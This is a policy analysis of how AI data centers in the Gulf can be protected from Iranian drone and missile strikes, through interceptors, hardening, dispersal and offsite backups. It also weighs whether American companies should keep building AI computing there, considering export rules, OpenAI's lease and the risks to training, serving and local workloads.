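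Short-range defenses at the site can stop some of the drones that get past national air defenses. Ukraine has gone furthest in using them at private sites. In November 2025, its government began an experiment that lets companies form their own air-defense units. AFP reported in April that 16 firms had received permission and that one, near the front, had shot down several drones with heavy machine guns on remote-controlled turrets. Others were training to use small interceptor drones, which destroy incoming drones in flight. Some models cost less than $1,000.

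The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts the success rate of interceptor drones at over 60% per mission. If each attempt has a 60% chance and attempts are independent, sending three interceptors at each attacking drone stops about 94% of them. If a national system already stops 95% of drones, adding this second layer would cut the chance that at least one of 20 drones gets through from 64% to about 6%. The interceptors would cost a few thousand dollars per attacking drone, and the owner would also have to pay for sensors and for trained crews day and night.

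The results so far are modest. Ukrinform's *Svyrydenko* reports that 25 companies had joined the project and together shot down more than ten drones. Russia fired nearly 1,000 at Ukraine in one day in March. Interceptor drones and machine guns cannot stop ballistic missiles. Debris from a drone shot down near a building can still start a fire, and jamming can disrupt phones and aircraft navigation nearby.

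### Nets, concrete and bunkers

Passive defenses limit the damage without shooting anything down. In January 2026, before the war, JIATF 401, a US military task force on drones, issued *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure*, a guide that groups these defenses under three headings: harden, obscure and perimeter. Owners can put up nets and solid barriers, make important equipment harder to see, and control more of the ground from which someone could fly a drone. Hardening "does not mean enclosing an entire facility", according to the guide, as quoted in The War Zone's *Hardened Structures, Nets For Drone Defense Front And Center*. The task force had small drones in mind, which are much lighter than a Shahed.

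Russian companies have used nets and metal barriers against larger Ukrainian drones, and Russia has also tried smoke screens. In a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft acknowledged that many such defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*). Nets are cheap and quick to install, so they may still be worth having if they make a drone explode a few meters before it reaches a wall.

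Reinforced concrete gives better protection against a drone's explosive, but it is difficult to add to an existing building. A layer half a meter thick weighs about 1.2 tonnes per square meter, so covering a hall of 10,000 square meters would add about 12,000 tonnes, which the original columns were probably not built to carry. The power and cooling equipment would also need protection, because the servers cannot run without it. A large ballistic missile could still break through many reinforced roofs.

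An underground data center has soil or rock above it as well as concrete. Larry Hall, who owns the American bunker company Survival Condo, told Jones that a new data center bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as building above ground. He estimated that construction would take over three years, compared with one and a half to three years for an ordinary site. Hall has a reason to make bunkers sound affordable because he sells them. Jones notes that costs in the Middle East may be higher, depending on the terrain.

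The building is a small part of an AI data center's cost. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of Stargate UAE's one gigawatt at $30 billion. If the project needs 4 million square feet, which is plausible, spending an extra $1,000 per square foot on protection would add $4 billion, or 13%.

Heat may be a bigger obstacle than cost to putting data centers underground. A rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a bunker with 1,000 AI racks running at that level has to get rid of at least 100 megawatts. The cooling system has to release that heat outside, which means some equipment stays at the surface. Underground data centers are also harder to expand and maintain.

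Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE government was revising its plan for the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi AI campus. It was considering building some halls underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling were also under discussion. The first gigawatt would go ahead with some added protection. G42 said that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision or what the changes would cost.

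Jones found in March that few companies were building data centers underground, and Reuters described only plans. It is therefore premature to describe a shift from cloud campuses to "digital bunkers", as TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, does.

In October, Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations that divide important data centers into three categories, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). The top category covers sites where damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour, and the ministry recommends building new ones underground or in bunkers. The second covers systems important to a region or an industry, and the third covers sites that mainly matter to one company. A site like AWS's in the UAE, which served banks and delivery apps, would probably fall into the second. The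 Insider reported that the measures could raise data-center providers' prices by up to 10%. Sorting sites this way is sensible because few countries could afford to put every server in a bunker.

### Many smaller sites

Four of Reuters' sources said the Abu Dhabi campus would probably become a network of data centers across the UAE. If the UAE spread 5 gigawatts of capacity evenly over ten sites, an attack that disabled one site would remove 10% of it. But each site would need its own power connection, staff and short-range defenses, and the same national air defenses would have to cover a larger area.

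Recent attacks in Russia show that dispersing data centers may help little when an enemy can reach all of them. In October, after Russia struck data centers in Kyiv, Ukraine hit three of the technology company Yandex's six data centers within a week, each in a different region. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) cites industry estimates that replacing the equipment would take up to six months.

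The UAE is small enough for Iranian drones to reach all of it, so building data centers abroad would spread the risk more than building them across the country. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) suggested in March that the UAE might have to look for sites abroad. Building there would protect its investments, but the computing would no longer be in the country.

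### Stored data and AI training clusters

Keeping a copy of stored data in a distant region costs far less than building a bunker. At $20 per terabyte a month, roughly a standard cloud price, a company can keep 100 terabytes abroad for $24,000 a year. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that keeping a distant copy was the cheapest way to protect data. It works against missiles, drones and fires, and does not depend on air defenses.

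A customer with a copy still has to switch to it to keep a service running. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that companies have had few real opportunities to rehearse a switch.

Keeping copies of data at distant sites offers less protection for an AI training cluster, because most of its value is in the machines. The Modern War Institute describes clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and warns that the largest campuses put "enormous economic and military value into a handful of fixed sites".

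The model is easy to copy. During training, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, which contains everything they need to resume. At about 15 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up about 15 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can send abroad in 20 minutes. If a drone then destroyed the cluster, the company would have to repeat only the training done since the last copy, perhaps a few hours' worth.

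But the company would need another 100,000 chips to continue, and few places have that many idle. Bloomberg Government reports that even a slight disruption at an AI data center can have long-term consequences for training. That is a fair description of losing the whole cluster with no replacement available, but it seems too strong for a short power cut if the company has a recent checkpoint.

Companies can move the work of running a finished model for users more easily than they can move training. One copy of a model needs far fewer chips than training does, so a company can divide the work among several sites, wherever it has spare machines.

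Hardening therefore makes more sense for a training cluster than for stored data, but it is worthwhile only if the risk is high enough. A second cluster as large as Stargate UAE would cost another $30 billion. Suppose that $4 billion of protection halves the yearly chance of losing the first one. If the chance is 1% without protection, hardening saves an average of $150 million a year and takes about 27 years to pay for itself, much longer than the chips last. If the chance is 10%, it saves an average of $1.5 billion a year and pays for itself in less than three years. Counting lost sales would strengthen the case for hardening, as would an insurer offering more cover for a protected site. An owner who thinks the yearly risk is close to 10% might do better to build somewhere else.

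### Who should pay, and who should control the weapons

Ukrainian companies pay for their own air defense weapons and crews, but the military commands these units, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Strengthening air defense*. Air force commanders use shared software to see which team is firing at which target.

A decree that Russian President Vladimir Putin signed in August lets the government temporarily take control of critical infrastructure if its operators do not protect it adequately, according to Antoniuk. The head of the Russian hosting company RUVDS expected customers to eventually pay for the defenses through higher prices.

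European countries at peace have been more cautious. Since August, French law has let certain infrastructure operators request permission to stop drones near their sites, according to EconoTimes' *France Sets Limits on Drone Defense as Germany, Austria Weigh New Powers* (2026). Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026) found that the technology was developing faster than the rules and that it was often unclear who could order a response. A Danish bill would let the armed forces install their own drone detectors on some private sites and order companies to share data from existing equipment. The state could repay direct costs if both sides agreed in advance, according to Teige's *Denmark Weighs Using Telecom Towers to Detect Drones* (2026).

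In the United States, data-center owners have mostly set their own security standards, and by the end of April the Trump administration had not signaled that it wanted new ones. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding argues that technology companies cannot defend themselves because they have no armies or air defenses. She wants Washington to share more intelligence with them, consider acting as a backup insurer and treat an attack on critical American companies as an attack on the United States. The last proposal might deter a country at peace with the United States, but it would have added little deterrence in March, when American forces were already bombing Iran.

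There is a good case for making data center owners pay for concrete, nets and backups. They choose the location and earn the profits, and if taxpayers covered the cost, owners would have less reason to build somewhere safer. The case for public money is stronger for national air defense, because it protects everyone in the area and because owners have no say in whether their host country or its allies go to war.

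The Gulf would probably do well with an arrangement close to Ukraine's, in which the owner contributes to the cost and the armed forces decide when to fire. A company crew that mistakes a passenger plane for a drone could kill hundreds of people, and a drone shot down over a city can land on a house. The military has the best information about what is in the air. For foreign-owned sites, RUSI asks whether governments should require physical protection and what the companies would owe in return. The UAE might reasonably ask AWS to pay for stronger buildings, but it is unlikely to let an American company run its own air defense in Abu Dhabi.

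Military protection could make a data center look more like a target. An interceptor launcher on the roof is military equipment, and an enemy may attack it even if the servers below hold only bank records. Soldiers at the gate could also strengthen suspicion that the servers are used for military work, although guarding a civilian building does not by itself make it a lawful target. Placing launchers some distance away, where they can cover several sites, would reduce both problems, while reinforcing buildings with concrete and keeping backups far away would avoid them.

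However, Iran hit AWS's sites even though they had no visible defenses, only ordinary commercial security. In April, Iran's armed forces also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. An owner that Iran has already threatened by name gains little by avoiding visible defenses. The UAE's idea of moving military data into separate mountain halls might protect civilian sites better, provided that the military stops using those sites and Iran can tell that it has.

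## Whether to keep building American AI computing in the Gulf

A company can build a data center outside the Gulf instead of defending one there. By early December 2026, no large American company was publicly known to have canceled a Gulf AI project because of the war. Construction of the Abu Dhabi AI campus continued, and Amazon and Microsoft confirmed dates for sites in Saudi Arabia. But the UAE was reconsidering most of the campus, and OpenAI, its intended first tenant, had reportedly not signed a lease.

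### Project by project

The table gives the latest public news on each project. It draws on Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) and الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report that the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah published in Arabic. The information on OpenAI's lease comes from the Wall Street Journal article carried by MSN.

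| Project | Position after the March strikes | Latest news | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, first 200 megawatts | Continued: two buildings finished, testing under way | 8 December | Telecompaper |
| Abu Dhabi campus, later phases | Likely to move to several sites across the UAE | 11 September | Reuters |
| Ajman data center, UAE, 100 megawatts | Delayed, now close to delivery | 8 December | Nagraj |
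| OpenAI's lease in Abu Dhabi | Unsigned and apparently stalled | 14 September | MSN |
| Humain's Saudi data centers | Continued: target still above 6 gigawatts | 5 September | Al-Eqtisadiah |
| Amazon's Saudi AI zone | Continued: up to 50 megawatts by 2028 | 5 September | Al-Eqtisadiah |
| Microsoft's Saudi cloud region | Continued: opening planned for November | 5 September | Al-Eqtisadiah |

Khazna, the G42-backed company building the Abu Dhabi campus, took steps to protect its workers at the height of the war and kept building. The first 200 megawatts are a little late. Before the war, a promotional page gave the third quarter of 2026 as the opening date. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* gave the end of the year, and in December Khazna was only starting to test the finished buildings.

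The war may not have caused this delay. *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), a page from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centers, also put the opening in December. Its estimate relies partly on satellite images from November 2025, three months before the war, and on the similar building in Ajman, which was more than a year behind schedule. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE in January 2028, assuming eight more 100-megawatt buildings go up there. Khazna was preparing for the next phase in December. It is not publicly clear whether that phase will follow the original plan or the dispersed one.

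Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Stargate UAE, $37.9 billion per gigawatt, Humain's 6-gigawatt target would cost about $227 billion, so the first round would cover about 1% of it. Amazon's 50 megawatts are less than 1% of that target. So Amazon was still willing to build in the Gulf after losing most of its capacity there, but on a small scale and in a country where Iran had not hit its data centers.

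Google and Oracle have said little, and neither has announced a change to its Gulf plans. Oracle did not answer Reuters' questions about the redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus. Microsoft has also not announced a change to its UAE program.

Finished buildings and signed leases are better evidence of companies' confidence in the Gulf than silence or continued plans, because a company can keep a plan for years without spending much. In October, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) described the region's data-center projects as "almost entirely at the design stage". So far the Abu Dhabi campus has two buildings and no publicly confirmed lease with OpenAI.

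### Washington loosens its chip rules

On 10 July, more than four months into the war, the United States stopped requiring the Emirati government and approved companies to get a license for AI chips sent to the UAE, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI among the approved companies. The approval applies to named companies, not the whole country, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

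The rule also moved the UAE into a group of countries, mostly NATO members and other close allies, that get easier access to American military and dual-use technology. The UAE is the only member of the group outside the international agreements through which supplier countries coordinate export controls. Saudi Arabia is not in the group, so Humain did not get the same treatment.

The war made the UAE a more dangerous place for AI chips, but it also helped the country get these terms, which make the chips easier to send there. The Commerce Department's reasons included the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the strikes on Iran. The department's praise may add to the danger, because Iran has justified its attacks by accusing Gulf states of helping the United States.

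Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in return. The Commerce Department says the UAE helped in the war, promised to prevent misuse of the chips and reaffirmed its commitment to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centers. But the UAE had already made that commitment in May 2025, so reaffirming it gave Washington little new.

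Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the rule favored G42 despite reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China. She also accused Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, of secretly buying 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the rule would end the debate inside the administration over licenses for companies like G42. The rule also removed a source of American leverage, because Washington can no longer withhold one shipment until it gets answers about the previous one.

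### Why OpenAI may not have signed

OpenAI had planned to take 20% of the campus, but the MSN article reported in September that the lease was still unsigned. Export licenses were no longer the obstacle, because OpenAI had been on the approved list for two months, though Nvidia might still have been slow to deliver the chips. Before July, a shortage of licenses could have explained the missing lease, since it made little sense to rent halls for chips that might never arrive.

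OpenAI also now preferred to lease computing capacity instead of developing its own sites, according to Tom's Hardware's April report *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. This should have made Abu Dhabi more attractive, because G42 was paying for the buildings. But OpenAI needed the space less urgently. By the end of April it had contracts for 10 gigawatts in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026).

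Britain is a useful comparison because it had no war. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UK in September 2025 and paused it in April 2026. OpenAI blamed regulation. *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (The Next Web, 2026) describes an investigation that found the intended supercomputer site was a scaffolding yard with no sign of construction. The Abu Dhabi project was much further along. But OpenAI was already cutting back abroad, so the unsigned lease is not good evidence that Iranian drones deterred it.

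OpenAI has also stayed in the UAE. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in the city. One is a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to supply OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. OpenAI already runs models on chips inside the country, so it can serve local customers without renting a fifth of the campus.

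Most evidence about demand comes from people with a commercial interest in it. Khazna told Al-Eqtisadiah that it had seen no slowdown in customer demand or confidence. Jacopo Piccelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data-center operators in the region, said local investors were undeterred, but only some foreign investors were carrying on as before while others waited.

The clearest effects of the war are the damage to AWS, the redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus and the shortage of insurance. Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks, according to Reuters. The war probably also explains much of the foreign investors' caution.

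### The case for staying

Supporters of the Gulf projects point first to energy, because Gulf governments can supply land and power much sooner than American utilities can. That speed matters more than cheap electricity. A 1-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so if electricity costs 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi than in the United States, the owner saves about $263 million a year. That is 0.7% of the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to cost, so the saving would offset at most about a 0.7% chance each year that the site is completely destroyed.

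OpenAI's contracts for 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States weaken the argument that building in the Gulf is faster, but they do not refute it. Contracted capacity may not be running yet, and American sites can still wait years for power.

Gulf states also have money that AI companies need. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion in July for one of the largest AI funds ever. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). But an American company can take Gulf investment without putting its chips in the Gulf, unless the investors insist on it. The UAE is already paying for AI sites in the United States.

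Another argument for building in the Gulf is that Chinese companies could step in if the United States pulled back. When the Biden administration restricted chip sales to the region in late 2023, Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few or no conditions, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR. The Trump administration's policy rests partly on this concern, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get American technology. Before the war, Egan doubted that Chinese chipmakers could supply the Gulf soon.

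Even if Egan was wrong, the argument supports only selling the Gulf enough chips for its own needs, not serving the rest of the world from there or training the best American models there. A bank in Dubai that can rent American chips has little reason to buy Chinese ones, whether the site has 200 megawatts or 5 gigawatts.

The UAE's air defenses also give supporters some encouragement. In the first days of the war, they stopped most Iranian drones, and Microsoft's cloud kept working. Jesse Marks thinks Gulf states can defend data centers much as they defend refineries. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat now at the Middle East Institute, told Reuters that better protection was "vitally necessary" to reassure investors. He called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens.

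However, a site that kept running is good evidence of protection only if Iran tried to hit it. Nobody outside Iran knows how many drones it aimed at data centers. In the UAE, two drones that got through disabled a cloud region, and in Bahrain, Iran attacked repeatedly. Iran's armed forces have published a map of Stargate UAE's location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which Iran has targeted. Nearby air defenses may protect the campus, but weapons that miss the base could hit it.

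### The case against

The best-known opponents, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, made their case before the war. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), they warned that the United States had escaped dependence on the region's oil and should not come to depend on the region for AI. Winter-Levy had also warned about drones before the war. The strikes supported that warning but did not test the one about dependence, because AWS customers could move to other regions.

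American companies' dependence on the Gulf will grow with the share of their computing located there. If OpenAI used all of Stargate UAE and all 10 gigawatts of its American contracts, the Gulf would hold about 9% of the total capacity. If it used only the first 200 megawatts in the UAE, the Gulf's share would be 2%, which OpenAI could lose without much trouble. If several American companies together relied on all 5 gigawatts in the UAE, the UAE could demand a lot in a dispute with Washington, and Iran could do a lot of damage.

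The comparison with oil is also imperfect because a company can install its next chips in another country, whereas nobody can move an oil field. Chips already running would be hard to move quickly, because the other country needs a building and power for them. Dependence on Gulf computing would therefore last a few years after a company decided to end it, rather than decades.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes a related worry in Washington about placing so much computing power in states with "ambivalent ties to the United States". In 2026 the UAE sided with Washington closely enough to earn a reward, but its interests may differ next time. For example, it might want a quick settlement with Iran when American leaders do not.

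American forces might also have to defend the sites. They already help protect the Gulf, so defending one more site may add little to their work when interceptors are plentiful. If interceptors ran low, the companies would lobby commanders to protect the campus first. Emily Harding has proposed treating attacks on critical American companies as attacks on the United States. Under that policy, a drone strike on rented servers in Abu Dhabi could draw Washington into a war it might otherwise have avoided. Supporters of building in the Gulf could answer that American troops there already create this risk, and that Iran attacked the region in 2026 before any large AI campus had opened.

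Opponents can point to safer sites, above all in the United States. Sites in other countries are a less clear alternative, because projects there can stall even without an attack, as Stargate UK did. Oman offers a compromise within the region. MEED reported in October that the British company Yamna would build a $1.3 billion AI data center in Salalah, on Oman's Arabian Sea coast. Salalah is roughly 1,000 km from Iran and outside the Strait of Hormuz, though Iran's longer-range weapons can still reach it.

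### Three kinds of work

The risk of building AI computing in the Gulf depends heavily on what the chips are used for, but supporters and opponents often discuss "AI compute" as if it all did the same job.

| Work | Reason to do it in the Gulf | If the site is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Services for local users | Data rules, sensitive government work | Service stops unless another local site can take over |
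| Models for users worldwide | Available power, closeness to Asia and Africa | Other regions take over if they have free chips |
| Training a leading model | A large block of power in one place | Training stops until a similar site is free |

Abu Dhabi's government is using OpenAI's models to check permit and certificate applications against its rules, starting with food imports. Stanciuc reports that the models run on chips inside the UAE and that officials make the final decisions. If the chips failed, officials could go back to checking applications by hand. A hospital that came to rely on AI for urgent scans would find an outage harder to manage, and the UAE's ban on sending most health data abroad would limit the hospital's use of a backup in Europe.

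Local services need far less than 5 gigawatts. If one in ten of the UAE's roughly 11 million people used a chatbot at once, and each chip could serve 100 of them and needed 2 kilowatts, the country would need 11,000 chips and 22 megawatts. If AI agents that work all day raised demand tenfold, it would need 220 megawatts, about the size of the campus's first phase.

Public models are easier to move, because users abroad rarely notice where their answers come from. The company needs a copy of the model at each site and enough spare chips. If it runs five equal sites at 80% of capacity and loses one, the other four can carry all the work, with no capacity left over. At 90%, they would turn away about 11% of requests. A Gulf site is a reasonable risk for these models if the company pays for spare capacity outside the region. That spare capacity also makes the site a less useful target for Iran,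 since destroying it would barely affect users elsewhere.

Training is hard to divide among sites because the chips constantly exchange results and engineers prefer to keep them close together. A leading model can occupy one large site for months. Dividing the later phases of the campus among several sites, as the UAE is considering, would make each a less valuable target but would also make it harder to use all 5 gigawatts for one model. That would push the project toward running models instead of training the largest ones. Egan had recommended much the same division between training and running models before the war, though mainly to keep American control over the best models.

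### What the loss of a training site would mean

A strike would be unlikely to destroy a finished model, because the company keeps copies of the weights at every site that runs the model and usually in separate backups too. Theft is a bigger worry. Some disks may survive a strike, and firefighters, soldiers and repair crews may enter a building that very few people are normally allowed into. The weights in the chips' working memory disappear soon after the power fails. Those on the disks are safe if the company has encrypted them and keeps the keys elsewhere, but it still has to account for every missing disk.

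A company can also recover an unfinished training run if it regularly sends saved copies of the model abroad. The delay depends on how many replacement chips it can find. Suppose a run needs 90 days, and a drone destroys the site on day 60. A cluster of the same size could finish the work in the remaining 30 days, but one a quarter as large would need 120 days, making the model three months late. A hit on one hall would do much less harm. If it destroyed a fifth of the chips and the rest restarted at once, the last 30 days of work would take 37.5 days.

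A company could resume training sooner by taking chips away from other work, such as answering customers' questions, but it would then have slower service or lost sales. A large company could survive either the delay or the losses. But three months is a long time in a race between AI companies, and a rival with all its chips in Texas would have neither problem.

The chips would be the hardest part to replace. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that capacity would power about 100,000 chips, as many as the 2025 agreement reportedly allowed G42 to import in a year. A full gigawatt would power about 500,000, the reported yearly quota for the whole UAE. Under the July rule, approved companies would not need licenses for replacement chips, but they would still have to compete with other buyers for them.

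Iran could do far more damage to American AI by waiting until 2028 to strike. Because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, Epoch AI expects the first phase of Stargate UAE to provide only about 13% of the project's eventual computing power, for 20% of its cost.

American companies therefore have good reasons to run local services in the Gulf, and to run public models there if they keep enough spare chips elsewhere. They have much weaker reasons to train their leading models within range of Iranian drones. This division would be a problem for the UAE, because local demand alone could not use 5 gigawatts of data center capacity. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, told Al-Eqtisadiah that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's giant projects could end up as high-tech real estate with no servers inside.
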